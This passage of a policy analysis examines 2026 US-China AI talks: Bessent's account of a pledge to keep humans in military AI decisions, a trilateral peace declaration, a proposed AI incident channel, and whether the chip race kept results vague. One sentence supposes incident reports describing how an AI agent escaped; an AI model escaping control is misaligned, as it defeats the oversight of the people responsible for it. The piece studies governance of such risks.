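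Bessent may have turned Xi's general principle into a more specific commitment than Xi intended. Alternatively, the presidents may have agreed on the military point in private, and Beijing may not have wanted to publish wording that would bind its armed forces. The first explanation seems slightly more likely because Bessent's versions differ, and they probably wouldn't if he had been quoting an agreed text. But he attended the trip and had no obvious reason to invent the subject.

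Trump and Xi had a good opportunity to put the commitment in writing when they signed a "Declaration toward Peace" with Vladimir Putin on the day of their meeting. The three presidents agreed that nuclear war must never be fought and promised to talk about nuclear risks, but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) lists the declaration's other subjects as United Nations reform, fuel supplies and international courts, but not AI. Russia had opposed similar language on AI and nuclear weapons before, so a declaration that needed Putin's signature may have been the wrong place for the commitment.

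The commitment could still be useful. If American and Chinese officers meet to discuss military AI, they can start from the principle that a person takes part, then discuss what that person needs to see, how much time the person needs, and whether the person can say no. A more precise version would also help the incident channel, because a government that had promised not to let AI start an attack would have a clearer reason to explain an attack that looked automatic.

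### Did the race keep the results vague?

Bessent argues that competition and narrow safety agreements can coexist. In the CNBC interview he said the rule about military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

The talks continued that autumn even as the rivalry got worse, which supports him in one important respect. The accusation that the Chinese government knew came 12 days before the New York meeting. The Commerce Department announced its new limits on rented computing power on the Monday of the Shenzhen summit, and they took effect on the day the presidents met. Xi still called for closer coordination on AI risks. In Geneva, by contrast, Chinese delegates had spent much of the meeting protesting chip controls.

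China may also have cared a little less about American chips by then. Bessent said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they could buy with a licence, because China was trying to build its own supply, though he thought China was probably many years behind. If he was right about the orders, Chinese officials had less to gain from making access to the H200 a condition for talking about safety. The new rule on rented chips hurt more, however, because it affected computing power that some Chinese laboratories were using.

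The case against Bessent is that the agreements survived because they required so little of either side. Neither country has to slow down a company, delay a model or change a weapon to keep its public promises. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, made a similar point after the Washington summit in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). She said that both governments wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's value for global competition made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Harjani expected the alert system to change little about the competition, since companies on both sides would keep pressing for an advantage.

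The best evidence for this view is Trump's statement in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Trump was making the decision, so his stated reason is much stronger evidence than an analyst's guess about his motives. It shows that race framing helped keep limits on AI out of the results, at least on the American side.

The idea of a race does less to explain why the incident channel lacks details. A list of contacts would not slow down OpenAI, and a six-hour deadline for warnings would not help Moonshot train a better model. Even a president who rejected every limit to stay ahead could have agreed to both. Simpler explanations seem more likely. The two governments had only two months between Washington and Shenzhen, and the people leading the talks were also negotiating tariffs, coal and farm goods. The governments may also have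 agreed on more than they published, or not yet found anyone to write the procedures.

The contents of a report are an exception, because an honest description of how an agent escaped could reveal to a rival much about what the agent can do. Companies in a close race therefore have a reason to keep their reports vague. If the governments soon publish deadlines and name the responsible offices but can't agree on what reports should contain, competition will look like the main obstacle. If they publish none of the three, a shortage of staff or interest would be a better explanation.

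Bessent is right that the two countries can compete and still make small safety agreements. But he has not shown that such agreements can lead to anything that would restrain the competition, and Trump's words suggest that the White House does not want that for now.

### Before the Miami summit

The tariff truce runs until 10 January 2027, and in early December the two governments had yet to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country. AsiaOne reports that both matters would probably be left to Trump and Xi at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The AI talks had no deadline, and neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's reported remarks gives a date for another round.

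Trade could therefore crowd out AI in Miami, as it had in Busan. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) says analysts warned that the new chip limits, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington could test the improved relations. Trump's party had just lost ground in the midterm elections, and Congress was considering even tougher chip controls. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

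The two presidents could make some progress on AI without a long negotiation. They could name the offices that will answer the incident line and ask them to run a practice call. They could also publish the rule on military decisions in English and Chinese, which should be fairly easy if Xi agreed to it in the form Bessent described.
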